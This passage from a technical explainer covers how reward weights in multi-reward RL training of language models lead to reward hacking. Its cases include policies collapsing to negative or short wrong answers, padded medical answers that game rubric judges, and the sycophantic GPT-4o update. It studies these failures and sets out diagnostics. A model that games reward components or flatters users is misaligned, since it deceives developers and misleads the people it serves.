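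The same numbers show two different failures. With equal weights, the policy that always gives a negative answer earns more than the control policy would. On Qwen3-1.7B its combined reward is (0.021 + 0.999)/2 = 0.51, while the control policy would get 0.17. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the collapsed policy earns 0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.12, less than the 0.28 the control policy would earn. Training had doubled the combined reward from the untrained model's 0.06, but the result was still far below the reward of a policy that the same model could reach. Developers who checked the new weights by comparing the two policies' scores would have concluded that 0.9 and 0.1 was safe.

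Giving negative answers is clearly exploitation, because no developer wants a negative answer to a problem whose solution is positive. Giving short answers is less clearly so. On Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses that were both correct and under 200 tokens rose from 4.3% in the control run to 15.4% with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If longer answers were worthless to the developers, the collapsed policy would be the better one. Few developers would give up half of the model's accuracy for brevity, but the scores alone can't rule out that preference.

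Without the control run, the brevity runs would look like an improvement, because the smaller model's accuracy rose from 6.8% before training to 15.5% after it. The untrained model's responses averaged 479 tokens against a limit of 512, so it probably ran out of room on many problems and scored worse than a model that guessed quickly. A hard test set can also hide the loss in accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same problems with equal weights, its responses shrank to about eight tokens, but its accuracy was 17.2%, not far below the control's 20.1%.

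### What the size of the weight changed

In the negative-answer experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, Li and colleagues also varied the weight on the faulty check from 0.1 to 0.5. A smaller weight delayed the shift to negative answers, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2% to 3%. The control, which amounts to a weight of zero, reached 31% accuracy, so the large change in outcome occurs somewhere between weights of 0 and 0.1.

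On Qwen3-4B, lowering the weight of correctness from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced accuracy with negative answers from 49.2% to 3.4% (last two rows of the table). Everything else was the same, so this is the best evidence in these experiments that changing a weight can by itself cause exploitation. Each result appears to come from a single run, but the gap is far larger than the evaluation noise of about two percentage points.

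Negative answers did not take over in the larger model at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, possibly because it started solving problems before they became common enough. The model was no more accurate at the start, but its 50% accuracy in the control run suggests that it learned faster. Short responses did take over in the same model at the same weights. They were more common than negative answers at the start, and training on correctness alone made them more common still, so there were many more of them to reinforce.

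The resistance might also have been temporary. With equal weights and the faulty check in its reward, Qwen3-30B-A3B was about as accurate as its control for most of its 500 steps, but then its accuracy fell to 4.4%, against 70.8% for the control. Starting out accurate didn't protect models trained with equal weights either. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B began with accuracies of 50% and 55% on an easier set of problems, and both ended below 7%.

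Neither of the two KL penalty strengths tested prevented collapse while still letting the models learn. With equal weights and β = 0.01, both Qwen models collapsed under both rewards. With β = 1, they learned almost nothing, and accuracy stayed between 5% and 8%.

One of the equal-weight runs, which redefined brevity as fewer than 128 tokens, had a milder result. Llama-3.1-8B learned to fit its reasoning within that limit and kept an accuracy of at least 55%, compared with 77% for the control. A developer who needed short answers might well accept the lower accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B, trained with the same rewards and weights, guessed without reasoning and got less than 30% right.

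These results mean that checks on the assistant after the cut should cover more than the flattery rule. Correctness keeps its weight of 0.3, but it is the hardest of the three components to earn, and approval makes up a larger share of the total weight after the cut.

### Equal weights, different outcomes

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with equal weights on accuracy, a required format and length control, so that the combined reward could reach 3. Between steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy from the combined reward shows that the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, a gain about four times the loss in accuracy. The policy had switched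 to short, correctly formatted, wrong answers.

A fall in accuracy like this makes recovery harder, because the policy can't learn anything about accuracy from a group with no correct responses. If all the problems were equally difficult, about 9% of groups of eight responses would contain no correct response at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47% at 0.090.

The same fixed weights had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-Math-7B, a base model that solved few of the test problems before training. Its accuracy nearly doubled. The scores below are averages over three sets of competition problems, on a scale of 0 to 100.

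| Model and weights (accuracy, format, length) | Accuracy | Format | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1 : 1 : 1 | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1.5 : 0.75 : 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, untrained | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, 1 : 1 : 1 | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |

Qwen3-4B had far more accuracy to lose, and it may also have depended more on long solutions. On hard problems, a long solution can hit the 3,000-token limit before the model closes the required tags, and the model then misses the format and length rewards too.

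A rough calculation shows how this could favour guessing. Suppose a full attempt is right half the time if it finishes, and a short guess is right one time in ten. Both earn the other two rewards, but an unfinished attempt earns nothing. If each reward has a weight of 1, a finished attempt earns 2.5 on average and a guess earns 2.1, so guessing earns more once over 16% of full attempts fail to finish. If accuracy has a weight of 1.5 and the other two have 0.75 each, the averages are 2.25 and 1.65, and the threshold rises to 27%. Extra weight on accuracy therefore helps, but guessing can still earn more on problems where long solutions often fail to finish.

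Only the two trained Qwen3-4B rows isolate the effect of the weights. When accuracy has a third of the total weight instead of half, the accuracy score is 8.4 points lower, and the format and length scores are each about 3 points lower. Because all three scores are lower, it is hard to call this a trade-off. The short wrong answers make the decline exploitation on any plausible view of what a mathematics model is for.

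The fall from the untrained model's accuracy of 55.9 is harder to attribute to the weights. Yuan and colleagues didn't report a run on accuracy alone, so reinforcement learning on this data might have lowered accuracy somewhat whatever the weights. That effect was probably small, because their own method, which adjusts the weights during training, reached 60.7 on the same data. The choice of algorithm also mattered more than the change of weights. With equal weights, GDPO finished at an accuracy of 52.5 and PPO at 54.3, compared with GRPO's 37.5. PPO's format score was only 53.5, so it kept its accuracy higher partly by learning less of the other reward components.

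Outcomes also differed between tasks for a single model. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions from supplied passages, weighting correctness and citation quality equally. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, both scores rose, and correctness went from 45.8 to 60.0. On ELI5, whose questions ask for simple explanations, the citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7 while correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. The average of the two correctness scores rose, so reporting only that average would have hidden the loss on ELI5.

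In a third experiment, on open-ended requests, a single reward model scored three components: helpfulness, correctness and coherence. They were highly correlated and all three improved, as the covariance law predicts for components that support each other. But the same model supplied the training rewards and the final scores, so any response it scored too highly in training would also have been scored too highly in the evaluation.

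### A cut that did little harm

Liu and colleagues varied a weight on its own and found that it hardly mattered. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The weight on correctness was always 1, and the weight on length went from 1 down to 0.25. These are the results with GRPO:

| Weight on length | Accuracy, five benchmarks | Over the limit, five benchmarks | Accuracy, AIME | Over the limit, AIME |
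| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 68.0% | 54.2% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| 1.0 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.75 | 67.8% | 1.0% | 51.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 0.9% | 52.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 4.9% |

Halving the weight did not change the average rate of overlong responses. Cutting it to a quarter roughly doubled the rate, but from a very low level. On AIME, the hardest of the benchmarks, accuracy rose by 3.1 points over the whole range of weights, while overlong responses rose by 2.8. This trade-off was intended, and its downside was small. The AIME figures are rough because they come from 480 responses, 16 to each of 30 questions, and the increase in overlong responses amounts to about 14.

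Liu and colleagues cut the weight of the length reward by three quarters to shift the model's priorities towards correctness, so they regard the lack of change as a failure of weights. They attribute it to the length limit being much easier to satisfy than the problems are to solve. For someone worried about blind spots, the result is reassuring, because the length reward kept almost all of its effect despite the cut.

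Standardization may be part of the reason. The untrained model solved 94% of the problems in MATH, one of the five benchmarks. If it did nearly as well on the easier training problems, many groups would have contained only correct responses. In such groups, standardization cancels the weight on length, so an overlong response is penalized as strongly at a weight of 0.25 as at 1. With GDPO the weight doesn't cancel in this way, and the average rate of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 1.6%, a larger relative increase than GRPO's, though still small in absolute terms.

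Rewarding brevity reduced accuracy only slightly here, but ruined it in Li and colleagues' experiment. One reason is that a limit of 4,000 tokens leaves room to solve most problems, while a limit of 200 often doesn't. The model was also much stronger at the start, so it already produced correct responses that training could reinforce. Even so, it learned the easy reward first. In a similar run on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, Liu and colleagues saw the length reward reach its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dipped. At that point, the run would have looked very much like the start of a collapse. Correctness then recovered, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

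The result applies only partly to the flattery rule. Both components are easy to satisfy, which helps them stay effective when their weight is cut. But a response gains nothing by running past 4,000 tokens unless the extra length helps it reach the right answer, whereas flattery earns approval directly. In the length experiment, the weakened component had not been correcting an error.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and gradual trades

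Other researchers vary weights in order to map the available compromises. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained LLaMA-7B to summarize news articles and Reddit posts with two reward models, one for completeness and one for factuality. They ran PPO separately at several settings of the weights (1 − μ, μ). As μ increased, the policies moved along a smooth curve from complete summaries to factual ones. The curve bulged outwards, so weighted sums could reach the compromises in between. (The main purpose of the paper was to get a similar curve more cheaply, by averaging the parameters of two models that each trained on one reward.)

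*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) varies the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. Training started from a version of Alpaca 7B and used two reward models with 4 billion parameters each. Larger reward models, with 32 billion parameters, scored the results. Here too, changing the weights produced a trade-off curve between the two qualities.

Both experiments isolate the effect of the weight, and both found what looks like an intended trade-off, but neither was likely to reveal an exploit. Rame and colleagues scored their policies with the same reward models used to train them. The helpfulness experiment used separate judges, but it held the KL divergence from the starting model at a target of 0.1. If that figure applies to whole responses, a behaviour found in 1% of the starting model's responses could reach at most about 8%, so exploits that began as rare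 behaviour would have had little chance to spread.

Behavior can change much more abruptly at the end of the scale, where one weight reaches zero, as the refusals of the model trained on harmlessness alone showed. Developers who extrapolate from the middle of the range could easily miss the point where refusals become dominant.

Whether a change of weight has a gradual effect also depends on how the components award their scores. In another experiment, *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* gives Mistral 7B two conflicting rewards, one for responses close to 50 tokens and one for responses close to 150. Each reward falls with the square of the distance from its target. Standard GRPO with equal weights produced only medium-length responses, and the algebra shows why. If the short target has weight w and the long one 1 − w, the combined reward is highest at

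L = 50w + 150(1 − w),

which is 100 tokens for equal weights. Cutting w to 0.25 moves the best length to 125, and cutting it to 0.1 moves it to 140. Every cut has a proportionate effect, and no weight causes a jump.

If each reward instead gave 1 to responses within ten tokens of its target and 0 to all others, a response of 100 tokens would score 0. The best policy would write about 50 tokens if w were above one half and about 150 if w were below it. Brevity and the faulty check in Li and colleagues' experiments were all-or-nothing rewards like these, and so is the assistant's flattery rule.

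## Rules and rubrics: rewards with many small weights

When a reward has only three components, cutting a weight is a deliberate choice that somebody can review. A reward built from a written checklist may have thirty components, most with a smaller share of the total than the flattery rule has after its cut. Training can then neglect an important item even though nobody lowered its weight.

### Rules with fitted weights

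OpenAI has used written rules as rewards since the launch of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, explain how the method works. It starts from propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user". A second language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. These probabilities become numerical features φᵢ, along with the probabilities that the response belongs to each of five classes, ranging from ideal to disallowed. Requests that the assistant should flatly refuse had 20 features. The total reward is

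R_total = R_rm + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R_rm comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of known rank for each prompt. For a request that deserves refusal, these might be a perfect refusal, two clumsy ones and an answer with the disallowed content. They then chose the weights that minimized the average, over pairs of responses, of

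max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)).

A pair's loss is zero when the better response's total reward is at least 1 higher than the worse one's. If the reward model gives the disallowed answer 2.0 and the perfect refusal 0.5, the rules have to add at least 2.5 more to the refusal's score than to the answer's. The fitted weights therefore depend on how inaccurately the reward model scores these responses, and developers who replace or rescale the reward model need to fit the weights again.

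Developers could use the same data to quickly test the effect of lowering a weight. Before any reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues counted how often a flawed response outranked the ideal one in comparisons they had not used for fitting, and this count could be repeated with the weight lowered. The test covers only the faults that somebody thought to generate.

In a human evaluation, the model trained with rules avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of its responses and answered 97.0% of acceptable requests. A model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.6% and 98.1%, and one trained with human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7%. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the class weights by hand, from 1 for ideal to −1 for disallowed, and multiplying them all by 10. Hand-set weights generally caused more refusals of acceptable requests than fitted ones, although they could make the model safer.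 Because these runs scaled every weight together, they provide little evidence about the effect of cutting just one.

In the same project, a small share of the training data had a large unintended effect. Safety comparisons made up about 1% of the data for one reward model, but too few of them marked refusing an acceptable request as a bad response. The reward model gave such refusals almost the same score as helpful answers, and the first policy trained on it refused every acceptable request in the evaluation set.

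### Adding up a rubric

Fitting weights is practical when the same few behaviours matter across many prompts. A rubric's criteria are specific to one prompt, so developers usually assign the weights directly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a normalized weighted sum of the kind described earlier for medical tasks. If sᵢ is 1 when the response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights).

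The division makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Under GRPO it has almost no effect because group standardization cancels it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that adding up the scores is still the default in late 2026.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example of such a rubric. A user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. The rubric has 32 criteria with weights totaling 233. Listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points, stating that the pain followed a car accident is worth 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury is worth 7. A response that omits the warning signs loses 10 points but can gain 15 by repeating that the pain followed an accident and describing whiplash as a common injury.

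If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, the expected reward is Σ wᵢpᵢ divided by the total weight. Raising pᵢ therefore increases the expected reward in proportion to wᵢ, however hard the criterion is to meet. Recognizing an emergency takes clinical reasoning that the policy may lack, while reminding the user to drink water takes almost none. If both criteria have the same weight, training can raise the reward more easily through the reminder.

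### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with GRPO for 300 steps, without a KL penalty. It measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, while a different model supplied the training rewards.

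Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early; in a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. Answers grew to about four times their original length. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, including one against emergency referrals that are too wordy or indirect.

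The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time. All scores are averages over three training runs, except those of the untrained model.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
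| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Changed weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so extra length alone doesn't explain the fall. But the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still be part of the cause. The weaker KL penalty removed most of the gain in coverage and left appropriateness low. The stronger one restored most of the appropriateness but kept only about a third of the gain in coverage.

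Scores fell whichever judge was used, but the size of the fall varied. When two judge models compared answers without seeing any rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. This supports calling the result exploitation rather than an intended tradeoff. The evidence is weaker in science, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in only 1% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. The training data don't seem to have caused the fall, because fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric collection raised appropriateness to 66.3.

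### What the changed weights tested

In the run with changed weights, the researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria (13.5% of all criteria). They set the weights of formatting criteria (7.2%) and duplicates (11.3%) to zero, and gave criteria about needless tests (2.6%) a value of −1. Appropriateness was 25.3, about the same as with the original weights.

If the original weights were equal and the categories didn't overlap, critical criteria rose from 13.5% of the positive weight to about 38%, leaving 62% for other criteria. In the car accident example, tripling the weight of the warning signs would make them worth 30 points, and a response that omitted them could make up those points by meeting four other criteria worth 8 points each. The result is good evidence that tripling the weight is not enough, but a much larger weight might work.

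It also can't isolate the effect of any single change, since one may have helped while another hurt. For example, the run removed nearly a fifth of the criteria without visible harm, as expected if they were redundant, but the heavier critical criteria could have hidden some damage. The penalty on needless tests may also have been very small. If −1 was the weight itself and not a multiplier, it was about a seventh the size of the average weight in the car accident rubric.

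Errors in judging may also have limited the effect of the heavier weights. On the physician criteria, the researchers compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a judge from the same family as the training judge. That judge passed the answer where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on 27.5% of criteria before training and on about 45% afterwards. If the training judge gives full credit for urgent advice buried in a long answer, tripling the credit does not reward the policy for putting the advice first.

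### Criteria that must hold together

The researchers had more success when they kept the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. Their method, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and a response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. ProRubric splits the car accident rubric into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer that doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation loses all 59 points of the first group, a quarter of the total.

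ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause. The clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group's credit regardless of what else the answer contains.

Suppose group k has weight W_k, the whole rubric has weight W, and the policy meets each criterion independently. A small increase in the probability of meeting criterion i then changes the expected reward at the rate

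∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (W_k/W) × Πpⱼ,

where the product covers the other criteria in the group. Under a weighted sum, the rate would be wᵢ/W, whatever the other probabilities were.

Suppose ten equally weighted criteria are split into two groups of five. Under a weighted sum, meeting any criterion adds 0.1 to the reward. Under grouping, the policy receives 0.5 for a group only if it meets all five criteria. If it meets each of the other four half the time, meeting the fifth adds an average of 0.5 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.03. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, meeting the fifth adds 0.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.33. Grouping therefore reduces the reward for meeting an isolated criterion and increases the reward for completing a nearly finished group.

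| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty β = 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, and it also raised coverage. Grouping the criteria without rewording them accounted for most of that recovery. A judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall score did about as well, as did a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group, so strict all-or-nothing groups are not essential. None of these alternatives rewards any criterion separately.

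The recovery is partial because the groups' scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying others. ProRubric's answers were still 9,800 characters long. Putting all the criteria into a single group removed that option, but every response then got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of sampled responses, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 worked much better with ProRubric than with the weighted sum. ProRubric with the penalty scored 48.0 on appropriateness, and its coverage was still above the untrained model's.

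### Editing answers to see what pays

The same researchers found signs of the problem before any training. They edited each of the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in several ways and recorded how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
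| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrases keep the meaning, so their effect of about one point indicates the size of the noise. Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice lowers the score by no more than that, and naming an item raises it by seven times as much.

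Developers can use the same method to find out what a cut would make profitable:

1. Take the current policy's responses to a few hundred prompts.
2. Edit each response to introduce one fault that the component should catch, and write other edits for faults that it might miss. Include a paraphrase as a control.
3. Score the original and edited responses with every component, and save the raw scores.
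4. Add up each component's change multiplied by its weight, once with the old weights and once with the new. Nothing needs scoring twice.
5. Look for edits whose total goes from negative to positive, and have independent judges decide whether those edits make the response worse.

For the assistant's feedback on the short story, the results might look like this:

| Edit | Approval | Rule | Reward with rule at 0.3 | Reward with rule at 0.1 |
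| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say that the story shows a rare gift | +0.3 | −1 | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| Compare the writer to Chekhov | +0.3 | 0 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Remove a fair criticism | +0.1 | 0 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

Open praise is the only edit that starts to raise the reward once the rule's weight is cut. Adding the comparison to Chekhov and removing fair criticisms already raised it, and would do so at any weight. The rule doesn't detect that the comparison is flattery, and no component measures whether the response keeps its fair criticisms.

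Best-of-n sampling, described earlier, can find only behaviours that the policy already produces. Edits can test behaviours that the policy almost never produces, but somebody has to think of them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. One language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion in a rubric. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, an answer got full marks for naming Paris as the capital of France, although it also placed Paris in Asia.

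Training won't necessarily do harm just because an edit can raise the reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine and 18.9 in writing. After training with the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine but rose by 16.0 in writing, and the researchers couldn't explain the rise.

### Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's

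When a policy scores well on a rubric but answers badly, the judge may have applied the rubric wrongly, or the rubric may reward the wrong things. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate these causes with two comparisons. In the first, stronger judges rescore the same responses with the same rubric and weights, so any difference in score comes from the judging. In the second, strong judges compare responses with and without the rubric. If their preference reverses, that suggests the rubric is at fault.

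They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Three stronger models from different companies checked the results. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy went from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell back to 0.277. With GPT-OSS-120B it reached 0.316 and stayed there. (Mahmoud and colleagues also derived two monitoring measures, an exploitation rate and a self-internalization gap.)

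The judges made three kinds of error, in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied something it should have stated, or when it mentioned a related but different point. Grouping criteria risks the first kind of error, because a group is a criterion with many parts. In science, grouping the criteria with their original wording recovered little appropriateness, and ProRubric suggests that long groups overload the judge.

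A better judge did not fix the second problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Without the rubric, they also rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall.

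Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded additions. Criteria that reward including something held 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content held 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave changing the weights to future work.

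### When a larger weight helps

A weight that is too low is the easiest problem to fix, because the component already gives bad responses lower scores. In the assistant's edit table, open praise no longer raises the total reward once the rule's weight is above 0.18. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics may have the same problem with criteria that prohibit something, such as inventing eligibility rules. These criteria held 5.0% of the weight, and the share that the policy met fell from 59.4% to 53.0%. A modest increase in their weight might not be enough, because the weighted gains on criteria that reward additions were almost 80 times the weighted losses on criteria that check for faults.

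A larger weight also multiplies any error the judge makes in scoring a concern. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and deleted the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, compared with 93.1% when they deleted only generic statements. Deleting the required content rather than generic statements therefore reduced the expected reward by only about 11% of the criterion's weight. For the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 25%.

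Rewriting the criterion is usually better than increasing its weight. A ninefold increase would, in principle, make up for the weaker judge's insensitivity, but it would also make every mistaken award nine times as large, and those awards could then dominate the comparison between responses. Fan and Yoon give the example of a criterion that the response "considers the patient's location", which a remark about regional differences can satisfy. Changing it to "asks for the patient's location" removes the loophole, whereas a larger weight would only increase the reward for exploiting it.

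Changing weights cannot address a concern that is missing from the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested adding a criterion that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Its weight was between a fifth and a half of the original rubric's total. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, whereas changing the weights of the existing criteria had not helped. Some of this gain was expected, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physician criteria used in the evaluation. The new criterion was also a crude check that mostly penalized length.

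Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up separate scores. ProRubric on its own recovered 10.8 points, and the new criterion on its own recovered 8.2. Together they recovered 17.1 of the 28.1 points lost, almost the sum of the two. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and they account for different parts of the loss.

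A component can also guard against a problem that the reward doesn't address directly. The flattery rule, for example, discourages undeserved praise along with other praise. Raising the rule's weight would discourage undeserved praise more strongly but make the assistant colder. With a separate check on whether praise is deserved, the developers could cut the rule's weight with less risk, provided that the check's judge can tell a good story from a mediocre one.

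## Reports from production training

Companies rarely publish the reward weights they use in training, so outsiders have to piece together what happened from blog posts, system cards and interviews. The best-documented case in which a company blamed a change in its reward mix is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI, adding new reward signals reduced the influence of an existing one, which did not require lowering its weight.

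### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one model. This update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that memory sometimes worsens the effects of sycophancy.

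The assistant with the flattery rule shows how this could happen. Suppose its developers leave the rule's weight at 0.3. On the short story, flattery gains 0.18 through approval, so the rule outweighs it. The developers then make two changes:

- They add a component that predicts thumbs-up ratings, with a weight of 0.2. It scores the flattering response 0.4 higher than the measured one, which adds 0.08 to the gain from flattery.
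- They let the assistant remember past conversations. Its praise becomes more personal and earns another 0.15 in approval, which adds 0.09.

With either change alone, flattery gains 0.26 or 0.27, and the rule still outweighs it. With both changes, flattery gains 0.35 and training favours it, which testing each change separately would not have shown. The rule's weight hasn't changed, but its critical weight has nearly doubled.

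### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, where a small number of users try a new version, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

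*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds detail from New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Users in the A/B tests preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

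The A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward signal because they measured much the same thing. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the results it reviews in these tests. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should get good ratings whether its answers are better or only more flattering.

On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) to reduce the harm quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised several changes:

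- to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good,
- to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process,
- to give more weight to expert testers and interactive testing,
- to let some users try certain versions early and comment on them, and
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI had also promised, in its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to revise how it uses feedback and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither set of promises included measuring how much influence each reward signal keeps after the changes are combined.

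### How far the case supports a causal claim

OpenAI did not publish the weights, the components' scores during training or the identity of the primary reward signal. It also published no ablation, which removes one part of the training and keeps the rest the same. Two runs of the same update would have been especially informative, one without the thumbs signal and one with a larger weight on the primary signal. If sycophancy had stayed low in both, OpenAI's explanation would be hard to doubt.

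Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a slightly different diagnosis, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. The two diagnoses are compatible because overweighting one signal can have the same effect as underweighting the others.

Some of the sycophancy came before this update, though. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and those included the March version that the company restored. The new signal therefore can't account for all of the sycophancy unless OpenAI was already using something similar. The rapid change after the launch is good evidence that the update made the model more sycophantic, but the claim that it did so by weakening a particular check rests mostly on OpenAI's own early judgment.

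According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained its next major model with a sycophancy score as a separate reward signal. On an offline evaluation where lower is better, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the new component. Its addition also doesn't show whether the old check had been too weak or had never measured sycophancy directly, since it would be a sensible remedy in either case.

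### Adding user approval at three weights

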